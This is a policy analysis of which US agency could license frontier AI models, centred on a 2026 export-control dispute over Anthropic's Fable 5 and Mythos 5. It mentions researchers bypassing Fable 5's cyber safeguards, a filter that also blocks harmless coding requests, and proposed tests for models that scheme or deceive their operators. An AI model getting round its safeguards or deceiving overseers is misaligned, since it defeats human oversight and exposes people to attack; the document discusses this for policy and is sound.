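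### How an export licence works

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The core of the regulations is the Commerce Control List, which has more than 3,000 items, according to the Institute for Law and AI's survey *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. To determine whether it needs a licence, an exporter works out where its product falls on the list and then checks the destination, the customer and the purpose. Many sales need no licence.

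When a sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS and identifies the item, the buyer and the intended use. Under a 1995 executive order, the Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review the application, and they have 30 days to recommend a decision. If they disagree with Commerce, the dispute can go to a committee of senior officials, then to cabinet members, and finally to the president. The whole process is meant to take no more than 90 days. BIS may approve a sale with conditions, such as a ban on resale or a duty to report how the buyer uses the item. Licensing a frontier model would require similar expertise, and the process already gives a formal role to Energy, which knows about nuclear weapons, and Defense, which knows about cyberattacks.

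Other controls depend on the customer or the use. The Entity List names foreign organizations that American companies may not supply with certain items without a licence. "Catch-all" rules require a licence even for an ordinary product if the exporter knows it will help someone build, for example, missiles or chemical weapons. BIS can also send an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular transaction now requires a licence. BIS does not have to publish the letter or invite comments first. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that BIS has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

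If the bureau licensed them, developers would have less legal protection than under most licensing laws. The 2018 Act exempts the bureau's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. A company denied a licence can appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS. It can also sue, arguing that the bureau exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution, but it ordinarily cannot ask a court to overturn the refusal as arbitrary.

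### Where export law stops

An "export" can happen entirely inside the United States. If a company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The rule doesn't apply to lawful permanent residents of the United States. It matters to AI developers because they employ many foreign researchers.

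However, no rule treats a sale from one American to another as an export. The "in-country transfers" that the regulations cover are transfers within a foreign country. BIS could therefore forbid a developer to serve customers in Toronto, but in Ohio it could forbid service only to foreign nationals. Export law would not apply if an American criminal used the model to break into an American hospital.

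Export law also gives the bureau little control over open models once a developer has posted their weights online. LawAI explains that the regulations generally do not cover software that its maker has published for anyone to use and pass on. BIS might try to stop the posting itself, since putting unpublished data on the internet can count as an export, but the exception for published software would give the developer a good defence.

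With its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Biden administration tried to add the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to the control list. The rule did not cover published weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that BIS rescinded the rule in May 2025, but a year later the law firm Mayer Brown described it as a rule that the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce. Both can be right if the bureau announced a rescission but never formally removed the text. Either way, the rule is unlikely to return. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that the administration did not intend to reinstate it, according to Dunya News' *Regulatory action on chips, AI is coming, Commerce official says*.

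### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026).

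Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told the administration. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* says he made the call on a Thursday.

At 5:21 pm the next day, 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to have a licence to export either model or to let any foreign national use it, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.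 Its other models stayed available.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. One was a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance.

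The two sides gave very different accounts of the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

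Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later tested eight other models, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, also asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

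Anthropic's staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing a new BIS evaluation of the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

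By then, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old ones justified an emergency order.

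In return for the withdrawal, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for reimposing them and gave no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

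### Who called it licensing

Lutnick came close to describing a licensing decision when he wrote that Commerce had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Ten days before the first letter, Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress makes the fullest argument that this was licensing in practice. The think tank argues that the order served as a threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic before agreeing to limit the release of GPT-5.6. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It mainly fears that a president could use such a power secretly, for example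 by giving one party's campaign early access to a new model and denying it to the other.

The order drew criticism from people with differing views on regulation in general. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, written from a free-market position, asks whether the government now has a kill switch for every model with a flaw. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written by a supporter of serious attempts at AI oversight, calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" available. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of any standard process for evaluating security risks, which leaves officials with only blunt tools. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

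Some suspected that the export order was retaliation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. In August a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon over the blacklisting (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). That ruling concerned the Pentagon's conduct and does not show that Lutnick also meant to retaliate. An agency with published criteria could have answered the charge more easily.

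### Is using a model an export?

Commerce's order depended on a new reading of the law. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026). Customers use Fable 5 over the internet without receiving its weights, which stay on servers in the United States. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Mayer Brown reports that those opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote use by foreigners, which suggests that members thought the bureau lacked that power.

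Commerce's best reply is probably distillation, in which a foreign laboratory sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Access may therefore eventually give away much of the technology. The essay in Harvard Law Review responds by comparing AI models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. It seems odd, then, to treat an AI model's answers as an export because they allow a similarly slow and difficult reconstruction.

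Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, offers Commerce a better argument. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. A model's answer could meet that definition if it contained working attack code, and BIS could then control it. But to justify cutting off all foreign users, BIS would have to show that the model's filters could not reliably block such answers. The legal question would then depend on facts that Anthropic and the administration disputed. Rozenshtein thought the order had a plausible legal basis, but most of the other lawyers were more doubtful.

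The order also went further than one of its legal grounds allowed. The military-intelligence rule applies to a defined set of countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June to overturn the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which may leave the court little to decide.

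In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether Lutnick had carried out the interagency consultation and public notice that the 2018 Act requires before Commerce controls an emerging technology. They also asked whether he had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Mayer Brown suggests a more regular route, in which BIS would create a temporary entry on the control list with technical thresholds for all developers. That would make the controls more even-handed, but it would not extend them to domestic users.

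| Transaction | Does export law cover it? |
|---|---|
| A developer copies unpublished weights to a server abroad | Yes, if BIS controls the model |
| A foreign engineer in California receives the weights | Yes, as a deemed export, if BIS controls the model |
| A customer in Canada sends the model questions | Disputed: Commerce claimed so in June 2026, against its earlier advice |
| A foreign student in Boston sends the model questions | Disputed, because access may not be a "release" of technology |
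| An American in Ohio sends the model questions | No |
| A developer's American staff use the model internally | No |
| A developer publishes the weights for anyone to download | Generally no |

Other existing statutes fill few of these gaps. Before the June case, LawAI surveyed existing powers to track and license AI hardware and the training and spread of models, and considered the Defense Production Act especially promising. The Act lets the government direct scarce materials for national defence, and BIS already runs the system for doing so. In theory, the bureau could allocate chips only to developers that met its licensing conditions, which would let it regulate domestic training, as export law does not. But no administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and the renewal LawAI describes ran only to September 2025.

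Treasury's sanctions powers, which LawAI also lists, cover some cloud services. But they can't be used to restrict "informational materials", and a court might decide that this includes a model's answers. LawAI says, in short, that existing powers are not enough for a full licensing regime, though it correctly expected new uses of export controls in the near future.

### The record on chips

BIS is much bigger than CAISI. Congress gave it about $191 million in fiscal 2024, roughly 19 times the maximum funding available to CAISI's predecessor, though the bureau has to police American trade in thousands of products. In fiscal 2023 it processed about 38,000 licence applications in an average of 38 days, but in August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck because of turmoil at the bureau. BIS refused about 2% of applications in fiscal 2023. Companies rarely apply for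 licences they expect to be refused, so the low refusal rate does not prove that the bureau is lax.

The chip decisions reported in November 2026 raise more serious doubts. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Commerce then approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy the chips or build servers with them. Some of these companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military, according to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues summarize.

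By 11 May, the bureau had approved licenses for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to records that the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. No approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China.

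The administration has defended chip sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which is a serious but contested argument. The White House decided to allow the sales, so the approvals may reveal little about the competence of the bureau's licensing officers. But they do suggest that large companies with access to the president, which include frontier AI developers, can change what those officers are allowed to refuse.

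The Megaspeed case also tests the bureau's enforcement. Commerce handed the investigation to the Justice Department in late 2025, but BIS and its partner agencies did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, although they can list a company without waiting for a conviction. By then the Times had reported that American intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive a Chinese intelligence asset. Commerce has defended its handling of the case, and passing a criminal case to prosecutors is normal. Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, which may explain part of the wait.

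Commerce also tightened its rules on 16 November with an interim rule addressing a loophole that let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. On the same day, Senator Maria Cantwell sent a letter accusing the department of failing to enforce its own controls (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Tells Lutnick*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren had already used a statutory power in July to demand information about chip enforcement (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026).

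### The network-breaking model at BIS

The developer whose model can break into well-defended networks would not need a licence at first, because no control that BIS currently enforces covers the model. If CAISI told BIS about the test results, BIS could send an "is informed" letter within a day, and the developer would then need a licence before giving foreign nationals access.

Defense, State and Energy could review the application, and they already have secure systems for the record of the attacks. BIS lacks people who can attack the public version while the developer tries to catch them. In June it had help from CAISI, whose director joined the talks with Anthropic (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The most likely result is a licence like the 26 June exemption. It would let named companies that maintain widely used software, including their foreign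 staff, use the model.

The developer could then release the model to Americans without a licence. Anthropic cut off its American customers in June only because it could not separate them from foreigners at short notice. A developer that expected such an order could build nationality checks beforehand and keep selling to everyone who passed them. A skilled American user could still get around the model's refusals in a few hours, and a foreign attacker could borrow or buy an American's account. The developer's American staff could keep using the model internally, though their foreign colleagues might have to stop. The competitor a few months behind could release its own model everywhere, because the letter would bind only the company that received it.

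Congress could close these gaps by giving BIS a domestic licensing power. The Remote Access Security Act would not grant that power, since it deals only with access by foreigners. But relying on a new statute would remove BIS's main advantage over the other candidates, its ability to act without one. The case for BIS would then depend on its agents, its secure systems and its record with chips.

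## The Energy Department and its national laboratories

When BIS acted against Anthropic in June 2026, it needed CAISI's technical help. The Energy Department would rarely need outside scientists. Its 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the findings in the *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a bill that never passed. The department also has some of the world's fastest computers, including classified ones for nuclear weapons work.

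Three of the laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. Since the United States stopped explosive tests in 1992, their scientists have had to judge from simulations and smaller experiments whether the weapons would still work. Licensing a frontier model calls for similar judgement, because officials would have to predict how the model will behave in conditions they cannot safely reproduce. The comparison is limited, because physicists understand a warhead much better than anyone understands a large AI model.

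Energy also has a legal advantage over every other candidate. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A private AI model that worked out part of a weapon design might therefore create classified information on its developer's servers. Testers without Energy's clearances could not lawfully compare the model's answer with the real design, so any agency that grants the licences will need Energy for the nuclear tests.

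### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal, who had called for licensing in 2023, chose the Energy Department in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced on 29 September 2025. The bill would give the energy secretary 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program.

The programme would cover any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It has no revenue or spending test, so a developer with high spending but no sales would not be exempt, as it could be under the July FRONTIER Act. The programme would also cover a company that "substantially modifies" such a model, which could include businesses that adapt someone else's open model. The secretary could propose a different definition, but updating the threshold this way would be very slow because Congress would have to enact a joint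 resolution approving the change.

Developers would have to take part and, on request, give the Energy Department whatever it needed, including the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its design and training. A laboratory that had the weights could run the model on its own machines and test it without the developer watching.

The tests would estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a model deceives the people who design or operate it. Red teams, meaning specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would need to be about as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies. Outside assessors would also run classified tests where feasible, and each participating developer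 would receive a formal report.

Some of these definitions are too broad to test against. Loss of control includes any behaviour contrary to a designer's instructions, so an ordinary software bug would qualify. An adverse incident can also be a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition or healthy labour markets, and the laboratories' weapons scientists have no particular skill in predicting effects such as unemployment.

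Nobody could deploy a covered model, or publish its weights, without complying with these duties. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The Energy Department would probably have to ask the Justice Department to seek the fine in court, since the bill doesn't let the secretary impose it. FRONTIER's fine has a maximum of $10 million a day, so a judge could impose much less.

Within 360 days the secretary would send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, and would update it every year. The plan would have to recommend licensing requirements, outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest whether oversight needs a new office or a new agency. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Hawley and Blumenthal therefore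 left open whether Energy should oversee AI permanently, and asked the department for advice.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* showed no further action by June 2026.

### A mandatory test with no verdict

The bill's text has no approval step, but press accounts made the programme sound like a licence. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described "testing and approval", and Nextgov ran the headline *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

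| Step in licensing | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|
| Application | None; the developer supplies material when Energy asks for it |
| Testing | Mandatory participation in a classified programme |
| Decision | None |
| Conditions | Recommended containment and mitigation measures, which do not bind the developer |
| Monitoring after release | No incident reports, though Energy could keep requesting information |
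| Withdrawal | No power to withdraw a model because it is dangerous |
| Appeal | No special procedure |

A developer that cooperated fully could release its model even after a terrible report. The bill therefore creates a mandatory test much like the one in OpenAI's blueprint, but it doesn't give developers a release date they can count on.

The Energy Department might still be able to hold up a release. The bill does not define "participate" or set a deadline for testing, so an official could maintain that a developer has not participated until the tests are over, or could keep asking for more data. A developer that disagreed and released anyway would risk at least $1 million a day. Courts would ultimately decide what "participate" means, but few companies would want to litigate it. If officials used the bill this way, it would become de facto licensing with no published standard for passing.

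*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with catastrophic AI risk, strongly supports the bill. It regards the programme as a way for government to understand frontier models before deciding how to regulate them. Its main domestic criticism is that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally.

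That criticism is mostly right, though the bill gives Energy a little more power than the analysis suggests. Every covered developer must supply information, whether or not it plans a release, and can be fined for failing to do so. Energy could therefore ask about a model that a company uses only internally, but it would first have to know that the model existed, and no developer would have to tell it.

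Incident reporting is another gap. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has warned that testing before release is not enough and wants the government to collect reports of what goes wrong afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included the programme in a much longer draft in 2026, *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos* (TRUMP AMERICA AI). Title VI repeats Hawley and Blumenthal's definitions, duties, fine and seven-year limit almost word for word. It does not add an approval step either. A separate title provides for CAISI under a heading on voluntary standards. The draft would thus put compulsory testing in Energy and leave voluntary work in Commerce, the opposite of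 the arrangement in the three bills now leading the debate.

### Who inside Energy would decide

Contractors run 16 of the 17 laboratories under agreements with the department, so most of the laboratories' scientists are not federal employees. At Los Alamos, for example, the contractor is a partnership of the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and Battelle, a nonprofit research organization. Federal contracting rules reserve "inherently governmental" functions for public officials, and granting or refusing a licence is one of them. A Los Alamos scientist could test a model and recommend against its release, but a federal official would have to decide whether to license it.

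This arrangement would separate testing from licensing without a new law. Laboratory scientists would also be somewhat more independent of the energy secretary than CAISI's staff are of the commerce secretary, though not fully independent, because the department pays the contractors, assesses their performance and can eventually replace them.

The bill places the programme "within the Department of Energy" but names no office. One choice is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous agency inside Energy that runs the three weapons laboratories. The president appoints its administrator with Senate confirmation, and by law its staff take orders from the administrator and the secretary, not from other Energy officials. The NNSA has the right clearances and secure buildings. But its main job is to maintain the nuclear arsenal, and its leaders would have to divide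 their attention between that and AI licensing.

The department's science laboratories, such as Argonne and Oak Ridge, have very large computers for unclassified research. Darío Gil, the under secretary who oversees them, would have the broadest technical knowledge of any Energy official as a licensor. He would also have the most awkward conflict of interest, because he leads the department's effort to speed up science with AI.

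A new office under the secretary would avoid both problems, but it would start without staff. It could buy tests from the weapons laboratories and from other laboratories with expertise in biology or cyberattacks. This office seems the best of the three options, provided that Congress used Senate confirmation to protect its head from the secretary, as it could at Commerce.

### What the laboratories have done with frontier models

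Energy's best-known testing partnership is with Anthropic. In April 2024 NNSA began trying to get the company's Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. That October President Biden instructed NNSA to seek a broader ability to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks, working with the AI Safety Institute and the National Security Agency (NSA). He wanted automated tests and human red teams, on classified and unclassified systems.

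By August 2025 the partners had produced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes its task as distinguishing a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets. Anthropic planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. The project is encouraging because government experts helped turn secret knowledge of a danger into a filter that a company could use on ordinary conversations. However, it covered only nuclear questions, and the developer had asked for the help.

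In early 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. An NNSA spokesperson said Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and every use of its technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). A licensing office needs access to every frontier developer, including ones the president dislikes. Unlike a voluntary partnership, a statute could require the testing to continue.

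Other projects show that the laboratories can run frontier models, but not that they can evaluate them. NNSA (2025) reported that Los Alamos was running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, for national security research. A laboratory that can host such a model for its own work could probably host one for testing too, and CAISI has no comparable computer of its own.

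In April 2026 Livermore and Energy's cybersecurity office introduced an AI testing platform called Mjölnir. Utilities and others upload models and run simulated attacks to compare how easily an attacker could manipulate each one or make it leak information, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. The results can help a power company choose software, but a licensing decision would depend more on how much a model could help an attacker harm others, which these tests don't measure.

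CAISI has tested frontier models far more often. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none. It had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) also reports that experts from other agencies can take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. When Commerce created the taskforce in November 2024, its members included Energy and ten of the national laboratories.

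The two departments therefore already have a way to work together, though it is unclear from the public record how much testing they have done jointly. Some lawmakers would give them more to do. Under the June 2026 Great American AI Act draft, Energy would have run testing facilities with NIST and the National Science Foundation while CAISI stayed in Commerce, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Senator Ben Ray Luján's office used similar reasoning for an earlier bill, the TEST AI Act, which would combine NIST's knowledge of AI risk with Energy's computers and technical skills. Luján represents New Mexico, home to Los Alamos and Sandia, so he also has a local interest in the bill.

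### Should the main tests be secret?

The Energy Department could contribute to licensing mainly through classified testing. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon, a tester needs to know which steps work. A public test has to rely on textbook questions, and a model might answer these well but get the difficult parts wrong, or answer them badly but still provide one part that matters. Cleared scientists can check a model's answers against classified facts and use intelligence about what foreign weapons programmes lack.

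Secrecy also has a more ordinary purpose. Developers can train a model, even by accident, on questions that have circulated widely, which makes its score a poor measure of its ability. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, made this point in October when Scale published a chemistry test developed with CAISI. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence* explains that a September order directed agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

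Secrecy would be much harder to defend in the licensing decision itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against a similar arrangement in Trump's June executive order, which lets the director of the NSA set classified thresholds for cyber capabilities and then decide which models meet them. It says no qualified outsider can catch a mistake when one official does both. It recommends that federally funded research centres assess the models and that cleared agencies keep the final decision. The centres it names are linked to the Defense Department, but most of Energy's laboratories have the same legal status.

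Anthropic could challenge the case against Fable 5 because it knew which attack Amazon's researchers had demonstrated. If the evidence had been a classified report from a weapons laboratory, the company might have learned only that its model had failed. Its cleared employees could have read the details, but many frontier researchers are foreign citizens and could not get a clearance. The engineers best able to fix the flaw might not have been able to learn what it was.

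Judges can examine classified evidence in private, but they usually defer to the government on national security, and a developer cannot easily rebut evidence its lawyers have not seen. An energy secretary who wanted to punish a company could hide a weak case by classifying the evidence.

Hawley and Blumenthal partly dealt with this by asking for independent classified assessments "to the extent feasible" and for a formal report to the developer. They did not require the Energy Department to publish anything about a particular model.

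Scale's chemistry test is a reasonable model for what to publish. The company withheld the 600 questions but released general results for about 30 frontier models. The best models answered about 67% of the questions accurately, and they usually answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Publishing that finding informs the public without helping anyone make a poison. Officials could handle an Energy Department licence the same way by publishing the kinds of risk tested, the standard for passing and the decision, and classifying only the questions and dangerous answers.

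Most of the secrecy would be unnecessary in tests for loss of control. Testing whether a model deceives its operators requires no weapons data, and researchers need to be able to criticize one another's methods because they still disagree about how to design such tests. Officials might keep particular scenarios private so that developers cannot train for them. Classified testing therefore looks suitable for nuclear risks and for parts of the chemical, biological and cyber tests, but not as the basis for the whole licence.

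### Experience, range and conflicting aims

The Energy Department has some experience licensing private companies, but less than BIS. It decides whether companies may export natural gas to many countries, and NNSA handles requests to share nuclear technology abroad. The gas approvals suggest that the department has limited independence from the White House. In January 2024 the Biden administration paused decisions on new projects, and on his first day in office a year later, President Trump told the department to resume them. AI developers would expect the White House to control the timing of their licensing decisions too.

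A second doubt is whether the laboratories' skills extend beyond nuclear weapons. They do extend to cyberattacks on physical equipment. In 2007 researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands to its controls, which showed that hackers could destroy machinery as well as steal data. Several laboratories also study dangerous pathogens and chemicals. The department's expertise is less distinctive for attacks on ordinary office networks and cloud services, where the NSA would be at least as well qualified.

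Energy has published little on loss of control that would justify giving it the lead. The 2024 Department of Energy AI Act, which Congress did not pass, would have required the department to study models that deceive people or act autonomously against human intentions, and authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years for a wider AI programme. The laboratories could hire specialists or bring in outside groups, and their computing power would help. But at present, the claim that they can judge these risks rests mainly on their general scientific strength.

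Energy is also a major promoter of AI. Its Genesis Mission, which began with an executive order in November 2025, aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years. It has agreements with 24 organizations, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* (Edwards, 2026). By October 2026 it had 297 projects, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026). Gil told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that he wants government to take a "much more proactive" part in AI. NIST has also joined Genesis through its centres for manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026), not through CAISI.

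Refusing a license could therefore delay Energy's own research or anger one of its partners. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, the department's predecessor, in 1974 partly because the commission both promoted and licensed nuclear power. Supporters can reply that scientists who use frontier models every day will understand them better, which is true and makes the laboratories better testers. They can also reply that Congress could strengthen NNSA's existing legal separation from the science side, but this helps less because both sides answer to the same secretary.

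The laboratories' AI partnerships also bring security risks. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that sensitive data now moves among more organizations, some with weaker security than others. Compulsory testing would mean more of these transfers. If every developer sent its weights to one laboratory, that laboratory would be a very attractive target for foreign spies.

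### The network-breaking model at Energy

The developer whose model can break into well-defended networks would probably pass the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and have to join the programme. The Energy Department could ask for the weights and the record of the attacks, and it already has secure places to keep both. A laboratory could build realistic target networks, including the controls of a power station, and run the model without its safeguards against them. A second team could test the safeguards and monitoring on the public version.

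The national laboratories would run a better test than BIS could arrange, and probably a better one than CAISI could run alone. Energy would then write a report, probably recommending a limited release and better monitoring, but the developer could ignore those recommendations and release the model to everyone.

To stop the release, the secretary would have to claim that the developer had not finished participating, or ask Commerce to use its export powers. Neither would be a decision about whether the model was safe enough. The competitor a few months behind would at least face the same test, unlike under the BIS letter. Internal use would continue throughout, though Energy could demand information about it.

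One added sentence could bar deployment until a named Energy official found the safeguards sufficient. That official would have strong evidence for insisting on a limited release. Electric utilities would have a good claim to be among the first customers, since the model could find flaws in their networks before an attacker did. Energy's own laboratories would want access for the same reason, so the official would be deciding how soon the rest of the department could use the model.

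## Homeland Security, or coordination from the White House

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could test a dangerous model but not stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down, but would not require anyone to show the department the model first.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast. He joins the House Democratic leadership in January, so he will be well placed to try again if the bill lapses.

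The best argument for Homeland Security is that it already works with the likely victims. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps utilities, hospitals, banks and local governments protect their networks, and warns them about flaws that attackers are using. If a gang used a model to shut down a power grid, CISA would have to help with the response whether or not it had licensed the model. The bill's powers would also cover purely domestic use, which export law does not.

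### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets two tests for coverage. The computing used to develop a system must cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company running the system must also offer it to others and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

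The revenue test could leave out new models. A model released in March would have earned nothing the previous year, so its developer might not be covered until the following January, unless "such technology" means all the company's large models together. The department could settle this, because the bill requires it to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year. It could broaden or narrow them, whereas the July FRONTIER Act would let its regulator only raise the thresholds.

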